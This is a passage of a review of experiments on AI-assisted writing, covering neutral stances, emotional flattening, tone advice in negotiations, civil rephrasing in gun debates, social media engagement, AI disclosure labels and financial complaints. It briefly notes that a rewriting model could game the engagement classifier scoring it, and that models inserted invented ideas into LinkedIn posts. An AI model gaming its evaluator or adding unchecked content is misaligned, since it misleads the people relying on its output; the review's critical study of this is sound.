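In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy chatbot users more often produced essays that took no side. The models were used for different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that AI help makes writers look more extreme.

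In the British experiment, every writer had settled on a position before the AI was involved, and the model was used to argue for it. In the American trial, participants started with an open question about money and happiness, and some asked the chatbot for ideas first. A chatbot usually answers an open question with points on both sides, and a person who builds an essay from those points will probably take a middle position.

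Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 kept a "neutral" position 70% of the time but seldom kept a moderate one. Their results suggest that the model tends to argue too strongly when it has a side, but mostly stays neutral when instructed to.

The measures differ too. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted positions into only three categories and compared essays by different people. An essay that goes from mild to strong support stays in the same category, so the change that the British readers noticed wouldn't show up. Röttger and colleagues had people rate positions on a graded scale and compared two paragraphs by the same writer. The average writer can look more extreme on this scale even if some look more neutral.

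"Neutral" can also describe tone. Huber and Niklaus write that revision moved texts towards a more neutral tone, but they measured positive and negative wording, not which side a text took. A complaint can lose its angry words while arguing its case more forcefully. The directional bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured is different again, because a push towards "in favour" makes supporters look more extreme and opponents more moderate.

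## Smaller experiments on tone, negotiation and political conversation

Language models often make a message less emotional when they revise it, even when nobody asks for that. Yifei Wang, Yi Ding and two colleagues had models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, then used software to compare the emotional tone of the two versions. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral with every model and instruction the team tried, including instructions to preserve the original sentiment. Amazon product reviews changed in the same way. The team published the results in *PNAS Nexus*, and ScienceBlog describes them in *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*.

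Readers of a review can use the writer's emotion to judge how serious a problem was. Suppose a customer writes, "Boiling water ran down my hand. NEVER buy this kettle!!!" A model might turn this into "The kettle leaked hot water during use, so I would not recommend it." Both versions report a leak, but a reader of the second could think the defect was minor. The researchers were more concerned about studies of public opinion. When they repeated earlier analyses of climate sentiment using the rephrased tweets, they got noticeably different results.

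Software produced the scores, so they don't show how much of the change a reader would notice. In an earlier working paper, the team used VADER, according to Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment*. VADER scores text using a list of how positive or negative individual words are, then adjusts for signs of intensity such as capital letters and exclamation marks. A model that only tidied the punctuation of an angry tweet would therefore make it score as less negative.

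Abdulhai and colleagues found that revised student essays contained more emotional words, and the increase was even larger when the models had no expert comments to work from. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the tweet results, because VADER scores also depend on how strong each word is. Replacing "disgusting" with "unfortunate and concerning" raises the number of negative words from one to two but makes the language milder. Human readers in the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues also thought AI-assisted writers were less angry.

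Wang, Ding and their colleagues tested two remedies. They used software to estimate the original sentiment from the rephrased text, which could help researchers but not the person whose review was weakened. They also trained the language model further so that its rewrites kept more of the emotion. The results were promising, which suggests that revision doesn't have to flatten the emotion in a text.

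### Which changes of tone writers accept

In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer tested how readily people reject changes to the tone of their writing. Participants wrote a message expressing an opinion, then saw a GPT-4 revision that was either more positive or more negative than their own version. They accepted the more positive revisions more readily, and those who had written negative opinions resisted less than those who had written positive ones.

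These preferences could make messages more positive overall even if a tool suggested warmer and cooler versions equally often. Suppose 100 people who write complaints see a warmer version, and 100 who write praise see a cooler one. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second accept the revision, more messages will have become warmer than cooler. Saumure and Meyer call the model's influence substantial, but their abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, so the real imbalance could be much smaller than in this example. They also had the model change the tone on purpose, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often an ordinary request to "improve" a message would have this effect.

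*AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn and Klinger, 2026) found no preference for positive suggestions in two experiments with 1,532 people in the UK. Participants imagined that they were negotiating the price, warranty and delivery time of a bicycle repair with the only local shop that could do it. They wrote the shop one sentence about its offers so far. An assistant then advised them to sound either friendly, to make a good impression, or assertive, to get a better offer. Participants did any rewriting themselves.

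About half of them changed their sentence. In the first experiment, 49% did so after advice to sound assertive and 44% after advice to sound friendly, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, the figures were 53% and 45%, and the difference was significant.

This comparison isn't fully random for half of the participants, because the assistant used AI to classify the tone of their draft and recommended the opposite. People with friendly drafts were therefore more likely to get the assertive advice. The other half got one of the same recommendations at random, and they too changed their sentence more often when advised to sound assertive.

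The setting may explain why these results differ from Saumure and Meyer's. Hagedorn and Klinger instructed their participants to negotiate toughly, which gave them a reason to want a harder tone. The participants also knew that no real shop would read the message, so they risked nothing by being rude. People who write opinions for others to read may care more about seeming pleasant.

People revised more often when the advice was based on their draft. Between 50% and 64% changed their sentence after AI-based advice, compared with 36% to 40% after random advice. In some AI-based cases, the assistant also highlighted the word that conflicted most with the recommended tone. The highlighting made people more likely to revise in the first experiment but not in the second.

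### How recipients responded

Hagedorn and Klinger then had 408 other people play the part of the shop. Each rated ten of the customers' sentences on scales from 1 to 9, without knowing that an assistant had been involved. Different people rated the original and revised versions of a sentence. The table shows average ratings before and after revision.

| Advice to the customer | What recipients rated | AI-based advice | Random advice |
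|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 → 4.62 | 3.75 → 4.67 |
| Sound assertive | Would make concessions | 5.20 → 4.71 | 5.16 → 4.19 |

The friendly revisions had the intended effect. Recipients noticed the more negative tone of the assertive revisions, and it made them less willing to concede. The assistant had told the customers who sent them that sounding assertive would improve their chances of a good offer.

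Hagedorn and Klinger had expected assertive messages to win more concessions, because earlier research found that expressing anger can work in negotiations. One explanation is that the other side takes anger as a sign that the person will walk away from a bad offer. But a recipient who finds the anger inappropriate may become less generous. The people playing the shop also had no real job to lose, so a tough customer was no threat to them. A real shop might respond differently.

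The friendly revisions worked equally well whether the writers received AI advice or random advice. This suggests that the benefit came from the writers' own rewriting, and that the AI's analysis of their drafts added little. The writers might have done as well by rereading the message with the recipient in mind, but the researchers didn't include a group that revised without advice.

In tests, the AI also recognised the tone of messages correctly only about three-quarters of the time, so it probably advised some people to adopt a tone they already had. Hagedorn and Klinger consider the number of such cases negligible, which seems optimistic given that error rate.

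The results show that a writer can change the tone of a message as intended and still get a worse outcome. Someone who asks a chatbot to make an email "firmer" assumes, as the assistant did, that a firmer message will get a better offer. The results don't show how recipients would respond to a language model's own rewording.

### When only the writers judge the result

Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, studied counterspeech, or public replies that challenge objectionable content online. In their experiment, 550 people each replied to two posts sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, one based on statistics and the other on a personal story.

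The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group wrote without AI, and two could use AI from the start. The fourth group, of 146 people, wrote a draft first and could then have a Gemini model rewrite it. This group produced 291 drafts, each paired with the reply that was submitted, which show what changed during revision.

The drafts were similar in length, complexity and content to the replies of people who wrote without AI, so knowing that help was coming doesn't seem to have made participants write weaker drafts. The submitted replies were longer and more complex than the drafts, scored higher for analytical language and made more factual claims. This extra elaboration must have come from the rewriting step.

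Rewriting hardly changed the kind of argument people made. Between 85% and 94.5% of replies relied on logic or statistics, both before and after rewriting and for both kinds of post. Li and colleagues point out that answering someone's personal story with statistics can seem dismissive, and that acknowledging the experience and offering a different story may work better. The model mostly expanded on the approach people had already chosen, even where another might have suited the post better.

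Writers in the rewriting group rated the effectiveness of their replies at 6.16 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.69 among people who wrote without AI. They gave lower ratings for how well the replies conveyed their authentic tone (5.74 against 6.28). The difference in ratings for how well the replies reflected their authentic thoughts was not statistically significant (6.18 against 6.35).

All these ratings came from the writers, not from readers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rewritten replies were more persuasive. The researchers had also excluded anyone who thought the health risks of vaccines outweighed the benefits, which made the raters unlike the people the replies were meant to persuade.

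Li and colleagues argue that the writers were right to think elaborate replies are more effective, because earlier research has linked longer and more informative messages to persuasion. But the count of factual claims can include false ones, and a single false statement could discredit an otherwise good reply about vaccines. A better test would show vaccine-hesitant readers either a draft or its rewritten version and measure their views afterwards.

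The evidence that AI help encourages people to speak up is weaker still. Participants who thought their reply was effective were more willing to post it, and Li and colleagues present this as a way for AI to bring more people into counterspeech. But that link could exist because some people are more confident in whatever they write. Comparing the four randomly assigned groups is a better test, and willingness to post did not differ significantly between them.

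### Rephrasing messages in arguments about guns

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that did measure how recipients responded. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, the researchers matched 1,574 people in the United States into pairs who disagreed about gun laws and had each pair discuss the subject online. In randomly selected pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

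The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then one message in every second turn, whatever its tone. It offered three alternatives, each using a technique from research on how to make people feel heard. Suppose one person has argued for background checks and the other types, "That's naive. Criminals don't fill in forms." The alternatives might look like this:

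- **Restatement:** "You think checks would keep guns from dangerous people, but criminals don't fill in forms."
- **Validation:** "I can see why you want people to be safe, but criminals don't fill in forms."
- **Politeness:** "I'm not sure that would work, because criminals don't fill in forms."

The writer could send one of the suggested rephrasings, edit it or keep the original. Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, about two-thirds, which is close to the rate in the British experiment. They also report that rephrasings replaced 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798, which makes the totals hard to interpret. If 1,798 and 2,742 both count each exchange twice, once for each partner, the acceptance rate is still about two-thirds.

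The rephrasings that people chose contained more hedges, more acknowledgement of the other person and more uses of "I" than the messages they replaced. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, later models removed many uses of "I" when revising student essays. The instructions probably explain much of this difference, since GPT-3 was asked to help the other person feel understood rather than to produce a better essay.

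Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the assistant had changed the subject. They used embeddings to sort messages into topics such as school safety and mental health, and found no significant difference between the originals and the rephrasings. But this check can't detect a change in how firmly someone states a position. In the example above, "I'm not sure that would work" stays on the topic of background checks but is less definite than the original.

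### A better conversation, but the same opinions

The assistant mainly benefited the other person in the conversation. When it had offered at least one suggestion, that person rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable chats without it. The rating covered how far they felt understood and respected. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect opponents and let them argue for their views. In chats long enough for four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points.

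People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation as better, which makes sense because their partners had no help acknowledging them. But their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners'. Choosing a more respectful version of their own words may have made them more respectful of opponents, although the experiment doesn't establish why their reciprocity rose.

The 6-point figure comes only from the 44% of participants whose chats ran to the full length. To allow for this, the researchers compared those chats with equally long ones that had no assistant. This comparison is fair as long as the assistant didn't affect who stayed in the conversation, and the researchers' checks supported that assumption. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the benefits had lasted.

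Views on gun policy moved slightly during the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. This would disappoint someone who wants to win an argument, but Argyle and colleagues had predicted it and considered it reassuring, because they wanted a tool that would improve political conversation without pushing people towards either side.

People can feel respected by an opponent without hearing any new reason to agree. In this experiment, the assistant was meant not to change the policy content of each message, so the partner saw much the same arguments in kinder words. In the British experiment, the AI paragraphs that persuaded readers could include arguments and facts the writer had never thought of.

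Civility might still help to persuade in other circumstances, such as when the listener is undecided or over months of contact with the same person. The participants in this study took opposing sides on a familiar issue, and even the ordinary conversations barely changed their views.

Testing other issues is difficult because few people know or care much about any one topic that researchers might choose. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, a later experiment, researchers addressed this by asking each participant to name the issue most important to them and explain their position. A language model then wrote a counterargument to that position, and the researchers could vary its style. The model drafted new messages rather than revising existing ones, but the same method could test revision. Researchers could give participants an opponent's original message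 or a version with only the tone changed, only new arguments added, or both.

Until someone runs such a test, the negotiation study is the best evidence among these experiments that tone can affect a decision. Its recipients became less willing to make concessions after a customer's wording became harsher, although the terms were the same. Because making a concession doesn't require giving up a political belief, a kinder revision may help more with a request that depends on the reader's goodwill, such as asking a colleague to swap shifts, than with an argument about gun control.

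## Social media posts: engagement, and what a label does

Liking a post takes almost no effort, so a change of wording might win likes more easily than it wins concessions or changes political opinions. In some studies of whether AI help increases engagement, a model revised a person's post, while in others it drafted one. Some researchers counted actual engagement, some asked people how likely they were to engage, and some had software predict it.

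Stated intentions to engage with a post are weaker evidence than counts of actual engagement, because researchers show participants the post, while people scrolling through a feed may never stop at it. Predictions of engagement are weaker still, because they rely on how people responded to other posts.

### Posts that GPT-4 drafted

*Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement* (2025) makes the broadest claim. The first of its three studies used Twitter posts by Fortune 500 companies to develop a four-part framework (fluency, interactivity, information and tone) explaining why AI posts attract more likes, comments and shares. In the second study, consumers preferred posts that GPT-4 had generated. In the third, public relations professionals learned the framework and had a financial incentive to do well, but couldn't match GPT-4.

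This evidence is mainly about drafting. The third study, for example, compared professionals with a model, whereas someone who has a model revise a post combines their own writing with the model's. It is also unclear from the abstract how the researchers measured engagement with GPT-4's posts. If those posts were never published, nobody could have liked them, so part of the comparison may rest on predictions or stated preferences.

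Aldous, Salminen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding user engagement with cross-platform social media content*, also tested drafting, and measured people's intentions to engage. They gave GPT-4 transcripts of 30 videos that the news outlet AJ+ had posted on Facebook, Instagram and X in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a post for each video on each platform without seeing the outlet's own posts. The researchers then showed 892 Americans the AJ+ and GPT-4 versions of three posts from a platform they used, without saying who had written which. Participants rated how likely they were to read the post, watch the video, and like, comment on or share the post.

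Facebook users rated GPT-4's posts higher on all five measures. X users rated them higher only for commenting, and Instagram users didn't rate them higher on any measure. When participants had to choose, they picked GPT-4's version about 60% of the time on Facebook and 56% on X, with no significant preference on Instagram.

Even the Facebook differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.08 to 0.14 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. The result for comments on X could easily be due to chance, because Aldous and colleagues ran 15 tests of engagement, and roughly one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real difference.

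GPT-4's posts also had stronger calls to action, the lines that ask readers to like, comment or share. Participants noticed this on all three platforms, but intended engagement was generally higher only on Facebook, where posts can be longer. Stronger calls to action were therefore not enough by themselves to raise intended engagement generally.

The outlet's 30 Facebook posts received an average of 4,173 likes, but half received about 156 or fewer. A few posts received most of the likes, and a slightly higher average rating for willingness to click doesn't show which posts those will be.

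### Rewriting news tweets for predicted engagement

Newspapers rewrite headlines for social media in the hope of more clicks and shares. Pillai, Fokkens and van Atteveldt (2025), in *Engagement-driven Persona Prompting for Rewriting News Tweets*, had language models rewrite Dutch news tweets for the same purpose. They used software to predict how much engagement the rewritten tweets would get.

The researchers collected about 544,000 tweets from ten newspapers. They added up each tweet's likes, retweets, quotes and replies, adjusted the total for the newspaper's follower count, and classed the top quarter of tweets as "high" engagement. They then trained a classifier on 10,000 tweets, about half of them high, to predict the class from the text.

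Pillai and colleagues had three language models rewrite tweets in a formal, factual or casual style. In the most successful method, a classifier predicted the engagement of each rewritten tweet, and the language model received that prediction and tried again. The researchers measured success by how often a tweet moved from the low-engagement class to the high-engagement class. With GPT-4o, the best model, the rate was 67% for casual rewrites, 57% for formal ones and 56% for factual ones.

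These scores probably overstate the benefit. The classifier that supplied the feedback also judged the final result, so the language model could improve its score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. The classifier had also trained on a set in which half the tweets had high engagement, when the real share is only a quarter, and this would make it predict success too often. Even formal rewrites succeeded more than half the time, which is suspicious because formality is unlikely to make a tweet popular. A comparison with plain paraphrases would show how many tweets change class from rewording alone.

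The differences between the styles are more informative, since the same problems affect all three. Casual wording did best, but it also moved furthest from the original text. One tweet reported that a Russian discount chain was opening a store in Belgium while the war in Ukraine continued. The casual version added "Apart toch?" ("Strange, right?"), which turns a report into a comment. Two Dutch speakers who checked 150 rewrites gave them an average of 4.3 out of 5 for preserving content, but noticed that the casual ones often ended with a tag like this.

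Such a tag could be a serious change for a newspaper, even if it brings more likes. Readers would also tire of it if every tweet had one. Pillai and colleagues call their engagement predictions "speculative" and say they still need testing with a real audience.

### Counting likes on real posts

Likes on a real platform depend on how many people see a post, and feeds usually show popular posts to more people. A small early advantage can therefore grow into a large one. To compare wording fairly, researchers need to give each version the same exposure.

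In *When Humans Encounter LLMs* (2023), Huang and Meng registered a trial on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. They planned to have a company's employees write promotional posts either alone or with a language model, and to have a model write others by itself. Three new accounts would each publish one kind of post, and a fourth would publish AI or joint posts labelled as such. They would buy 10,000 to 20,000 views for each of 600 posts, then count likes, comments, shares and purchases.

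The joint posts would come closest to revision, although under the plan people could work with the model in any way, including by editing its drafts. Because each kind of post had its own account, differences between the accounts could also affect the results. The registry entry, last updated in August 2025, lists the trial as completed but includes no results.

Marketing figures usually lack this kind of control. For example, Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* reports that the fashion magazine SheerLux got about half its usual engagement on a post announcing its new AI avatars. One post isn't enough to tell whether readers disliked the avatars, the announcement or the video, or whether the platform showed the post to fewer people.

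Self-selected data can just as easily make AI look good. Suppose a company that sells a writing tool finds that its customers' posts get twice as many likes as other people's. Those customers may also post more often, use better pictures and have more followers. Comparing each customer's posts before and after they bought the tool would remove some of these differences. But people often buy a tool when they start to take posting seriously and are changing other habits too.

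### Feedback on drafts in small groups

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, avoided self-selection by building their own forum and assigning people to it at random. They put 680 Americans into groups of five and had each group hold three ten-minute discussions, one each on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. Each of the others had one tool based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, a set of ready-made replies, a generator of conversation starters, or feedback on draft comments.

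The feedback tool is the closest of the four to revision. After typing a comment, people could ask for advice on it up to three times. The tool might suggest clarifying an argument or adding a personal story, and people then made any changes themselves. Three-quarters of the people who had this tool used it at least once. In the discussion about cats and dogs, they posted the comment unchanged 42% of the time. They revised more when the subject was oats or basic income, and in the political discussion they most often changed their arguments.

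Comments were longer with all four AI tools, averaging 28.6 words in the groups with the chat assistant and 18.8 in the groups without AI. Conversation starters also spread participation more evenly and made comments more likely to get a reply. But comments received more dislikes with every tool, which a platform would record as higher engagement if it counted all reactions.

People in the groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters found the discussion less informative and of lower quality than people in the groups without AI. Møller and colleagues don't report this difference for the feedback tool. However, people in every AI condition except ready-made replies, including the feedback groups, gave lower ratings to the replies they received. In written comments, participants praised the tools' help with ideas and getting started, but many found AI text generic, robotic or impersonal.

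Feedback had one encouraging result. People in the groups that received it felt they shared values with 42.5% of the others they rated, compared with 33.9% in the groups without AI. The researchers suggest that a tool that helps people refine their own comments may preserve more of their individuality than one that writes comments for them.

Everyone in an AI group had the same tool and knew that it existed, so participants could suspect one another of using it. In the feedback groups, they suspected 39% of the other members of using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without AI. The lower ratings could come from worse comments or from this suspicion. Each condition also had only about 27 groups, and members of a group influence one another, so small differences between the tools are uncertain.

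### Whether readers notice a revised post

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, removed that suspicion by not mentioning AI until participants had finished rating the posts. Their study also tests actual revision. They first searched about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection for requests to alter an existing social media post. Their strict filters found only 53, including 17 for LinkedIn, the most common platform.

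The researchers based four instructions on these requests. The first was "Refine this post." The second added that the post should fit LinkedIn, and the third added that it also shouldn't sound like AI. The fourth was to make the post fit LinkedIn and include one new idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemma model each revised six real posts from before 2020 under all four instructions. The revisions were 42% longer on average, and the shortest post changed most, which fits models' tendency to pad short texts.

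Each of 214 LinkedIn users rated one original post and three revised versions of other posts. On a five-point scale, the revised posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.013 points higher for transparency, which covered how clear the post was and whether readers could tell what its information was based on. Neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error make an average gain of more than about 0.14 points unlikely.

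This does not necessarily contradict the gains in clarity and trust among blind readers in the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Those writers had to produce a paragraph on an assigned political topic, while many LinkedIn posts are professional writing that leaves less room for improvement. The study also used only six posts, too few to represent everything people publish on LinkedIn, and it measured ratings, not likes or shares.

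Posts that the models were instructed to add an idea to scored about 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness and about 0.24 points higher for transparency than posts they only refined. This result is uncomfortable because the model had made up the idea and no writer had checked it. Readers couldn't know that, so they gave the writer credit for it. On a site where colleagues may ask about a post, the writer might then have to defend something they never thought or did.

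After participants rated the posts, Joos and colleagues asked them whether a human had written each one entirely without AI. Participants identified 67% of the originals but only 43% of the revisions, for an overall accuracy of 49%. Since three-quarters of the posts were revisions, someone who called every post AI-assisted would have been right 75% of the time. Participants did worse because they tended to assume that a person had written the post alone.

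Asking the model to avoid sounding like AI didn't make its revisions harder to identify. Participants identified 45% of them, compared with 39% of those made with the plain instruction to refine. Claude's revisions were also easier to identify than Gemma's, although readers found them more trustworthy. Writers may therefore have to choose between a version that reads better and one that attracts less suspicion.

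### What suspicion does

Suspecting that AI wrote a text can lower trust even when a person wrote it. In a 2019 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which Joos and colleagues describe, people rated real Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. When participants believed that AI had written only some of the profiles, they trusted the ones they thought were AI-written less, but this didn't happen when they believed that AI had written all of them.

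The researchers called this the "Replicant Effect", after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. It suggests that the harm comes partly from comparison, because readers who think some people wrote their own text may think less of those who seem not to have. Most social media feeds contain both kinds of text. But Joos and colleagues' results show that readers are poor at telling which posts had AI help, so they will often penalize people who wrote without it.

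In the LinkedIn study, 64% of participants said they had considered whether a post sounded like AI when they judged its trustworthiness and transparency. Those who relied more on this impression tended to rate the revised posts lower than the originals. The correlation was weak (−0.18 for trustworthiness), and it could reflect a general dislike of polished corporate prose. Suspicion of AI writing might also help explain how petitions performed after Change.org added an AI writing tool.

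### The same post under different labels

Researchers isolate the effect of disclosure by showing people the same content and changing only what they say about its origin. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 such experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure reduced trust. People saw the use of AI as less legitimate, and trust fell whether or not they had already suspected that AI was used.

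Most research of this kind compares "human" with "AI". Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer also tested a label for content that a person had created and AI had enhanced. Their *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026) describes two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, who viewed Instagram profiles. Some of the content was emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and some was practical, such as information about a product. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives the approximate fall in emotional engagement compared with content labelled as human-made:

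| Label | Emotional content | Practical content |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced | 24 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| AI-generated | 46 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

People were also less willing to like, share or otherwise interact with labelled content. For both kinds of content, labelling a post as AI-enhanced had about half the negative emotional effect of labelling it as AI-generated. Wessel explains this difference by suggesting that readers accept AI as a tool as long as a person is still behind the post. Readers expect that most when the content is emotional, because they use social media to connect with other people.

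The timing of the label also mattered. When participants saw emotional content first and learned only afterwards that AI had enhanced it, the loss shrank by about 13 points. For content labelled as AI-generated, a late label didn't help, perhaps because people felt the creator had misled them.

These experiments used pictures, and people may judge edited photographs differently from edited prose. A travel photograph is partly evidence of how the place looked, so editing can make it less truthful. Correcting the spelling in a caption doesn't make it less truthful, but a model that adds an invented memory to a post does something much worse. If a label reads only "edited with AI", readers can't tell which of these two changes the model made.

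Stephan Carney, Ignacio Riveros and Stephanie Tully found a smaller effect in engagement data from TikTok after it introduced AI disclosures. Their paper, *Made with AI*, also includes experiments. Science Says reports that the data covered 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, and that posts with a disclosure received 7–8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement of other kinds, such as comments and shares. This is observed engagement, but TikTok is mainly a video platform. Its disclosures also cover anything that AI "created or significantly edited", so the figures can't separate revision from drafting.

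Creators choose when to use AI, so the disclosed posts may have differed from the others in more than the label. Disclosure also reduced engagement in the experiments, which deal with this problem. Participants felt less connected to creators who used AI and thought these creators had put in less effort. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to need skill and effort, as with some features of Photoshop.

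If perceived effort explains the penalty, a general label is unfair to many people who use a model to revise their own writing. A person might spend an hour writing a post about a bereavement and a minute having a model tidy it, but readers who see only "AI" may assume the model did most of the work. Saying what the model did ("I wrote this and used AI to check the English") might reduce the penalty, if readers believe it. Science Says gives similar advice, though its example concerns visual effects.

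Many people don't notice labels. According to Wessel, Meta's own figures show that only about 0.006% of users interacted with its AI labels, and platforms often design such labels to be easy to miss. This may be one reason likes on TikTok fell only modestly. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would make its labels much more prominent, so the labels' effect could grow.

### Persuasion under a label

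A reader who trusts a post less might still find its argument convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this with AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that AI had written the message, told others that a person had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it.

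The messages moved participants' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The label did not significantly change this shift, how accurate participants thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. In an experiment with true and false information, Fan Li and Ya Yang also found no significant effect of an AI label on perceived accuracy or credibility (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, 2024).

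*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes other experiments that did find a penalty. In one, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people thought a source less competent after learning it was AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because researchers ask different questions. Someone can call an argument unpersuasive because a machine wrote it and still change their opinion slightly after reading it. A label seems to affect people's opinion of the source more reliably than their opinion of the policy. This would also fit the Instagram results, where the penalty was smaller for practical content, since it matters less who wrote a policy argument than who took a holiday photograph.

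In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, AI drafted all the messages, and the labels named either AI or a person as the author. The experiment therefore doesn't show how readers respond when they learn that a person wrote an argument and AI improved it.

### Opposing views credited to AI

An AI label can even help when the reader disagrees with the message. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave people messages that argued against their views. Someone who favoured vaccines, for example, read a case against vaccination. Everyone on the same side of an issue read the same text, prepared by the researchers, but some believed it came from a person and others believed it came from AI.

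Across four experiments with 2,061 participants, people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from AI (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). In the third experiment, they were also more willing to share the argument and look for more information about it. In the fourth, they felt less hostile towards people on the other side.

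Participants thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. Zakary Tormala told Walsh that people often stop listening when they feel someone is trying to win them over. The evidence that people went on to change their opinions was only preliminary. Tormala also pointed out that the effect doesn't depend on whether the argument is accurate, so an AI label could also make people more receptive to misinformation.

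A result from live debates is consistent with this. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that people who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who believed they had debated a person. This is only a correlation. Thinking the opponent was an AI may have made people more willing to change their views, or people who had changed their views may have preferred to think their opponent was an AI.

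The advantage depends on the AI's reputation for neutrality, which a warning can damage. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data favoured sources from the political party they opposed.

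Readers do not always treat AI as neutral. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, asked people to choose between news stories from different sources. Participants trusted news credited to AI about as little as news from outlets on the opposing side, and were about as reluctant to read it. They strongly preferred outlets that shared their views. This held for both divisive and less divisive issues, and regardless of people's attitudes to AI.

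Lu and colleagues gave people an opposing argument to read, so an AI source only had to seem better than a human opponent, whereas people in the news experiment could choose a source they already liked. An AI label may therefore make people more willing to consider an opposing argument they are given, without making them seek one out.

It is also unclear whether writers could gain this advantage by disclosing AI help. Readers in Lu and colleagues' experiments thought that the argument came from AI itself, which they didn't see as having a side. A person who has a model revise a political comment still has a side, even if the comment is labeled "edited with AI". Readers who see that label might trust the writer less, as they do other AI-assisted writers, without seeing the writer as neutral.

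Crediting AI could also waste one of a human writer's strengths. Walsh describes separate research by Robb Willer and colleagues in which unlabelled political messages by AI and by people were about equally persuasive. Readers found the AI messages convincing for their logic and facts, and the human ones for their stories and personal experience. The hospital worker's post about the late bus depends on readers believing that a real person walks home for 40 minutes in the dark. If an AI label makes them doubt that, a more neutral tone is unlikely to make up for it.

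## Complaints and petitions: results outside the laboratory

Likes are weak evidence that a message achieved its purpose. Complaints and petitions have clearer results, such as redress from a company or signatures from supporters. Two large studies have measured these results. In one, Americans who probably used AI to write complaints about financial companies got redress more often than those who didn't. In the other, petitions on Change.org became longer and better written after the site gave its users an AI writing tool, but they didn't attract more support.

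### Complaints about American financial companies

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency, takes complaints about products such as loans, credit cards and credit reports. It forwards each complaint to the company, which has 15 days to give a first response and up to 60 more for a final one. The company then records whether it gave monetary relief, non-monetary relief (such as correcting a credit report), only an explanation, or nothing. The agency publishes these outcomes, along with the customer's description of the problem if the customer agrees.

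Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They ran each one through a commercial AI detector and classed it as "likely AI" if it scored at least 99%. Almost no complaints reached that score before ChatGPT's release, but 9.8% did by March 2024.

The true share was probably higher. *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes a test of the detector on 100 human-written complaints and ChatGPT-edited versions of them. The median score was 0.38% for the originals and 99.69% for the edited versions. But a quarter of the edited versions scored below 96%, so a 99% threshold would miss between a quarter and a half of them. *Computational Approaches to Understanding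 Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives higher estimates for complaints in the same database between January and August 2024, including 17.4% in California and 16.6% in New York.

The test also shows that the detector flags many texts that a person wrote and a model revised. It can't distinguish them from texts that a model drafted, so nobody knows how many of the likely-AI complaints began as the customer's own draft.

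After ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of likely-AI complaints won some form of relief, compared with 39.9% of complaints that scored 5% or less. (The earlier version gives 56.3% for likely-AI complaints over a shorter period, but its own regression implies 43.7%. The higher figure appears to be the share that won nothing.)

Part of the gap comes from differences in what people complained about. It shrank from 9.4 percentage points to roughly 5 when Shin and colleagues controlled for the date and about 200 types of issue.

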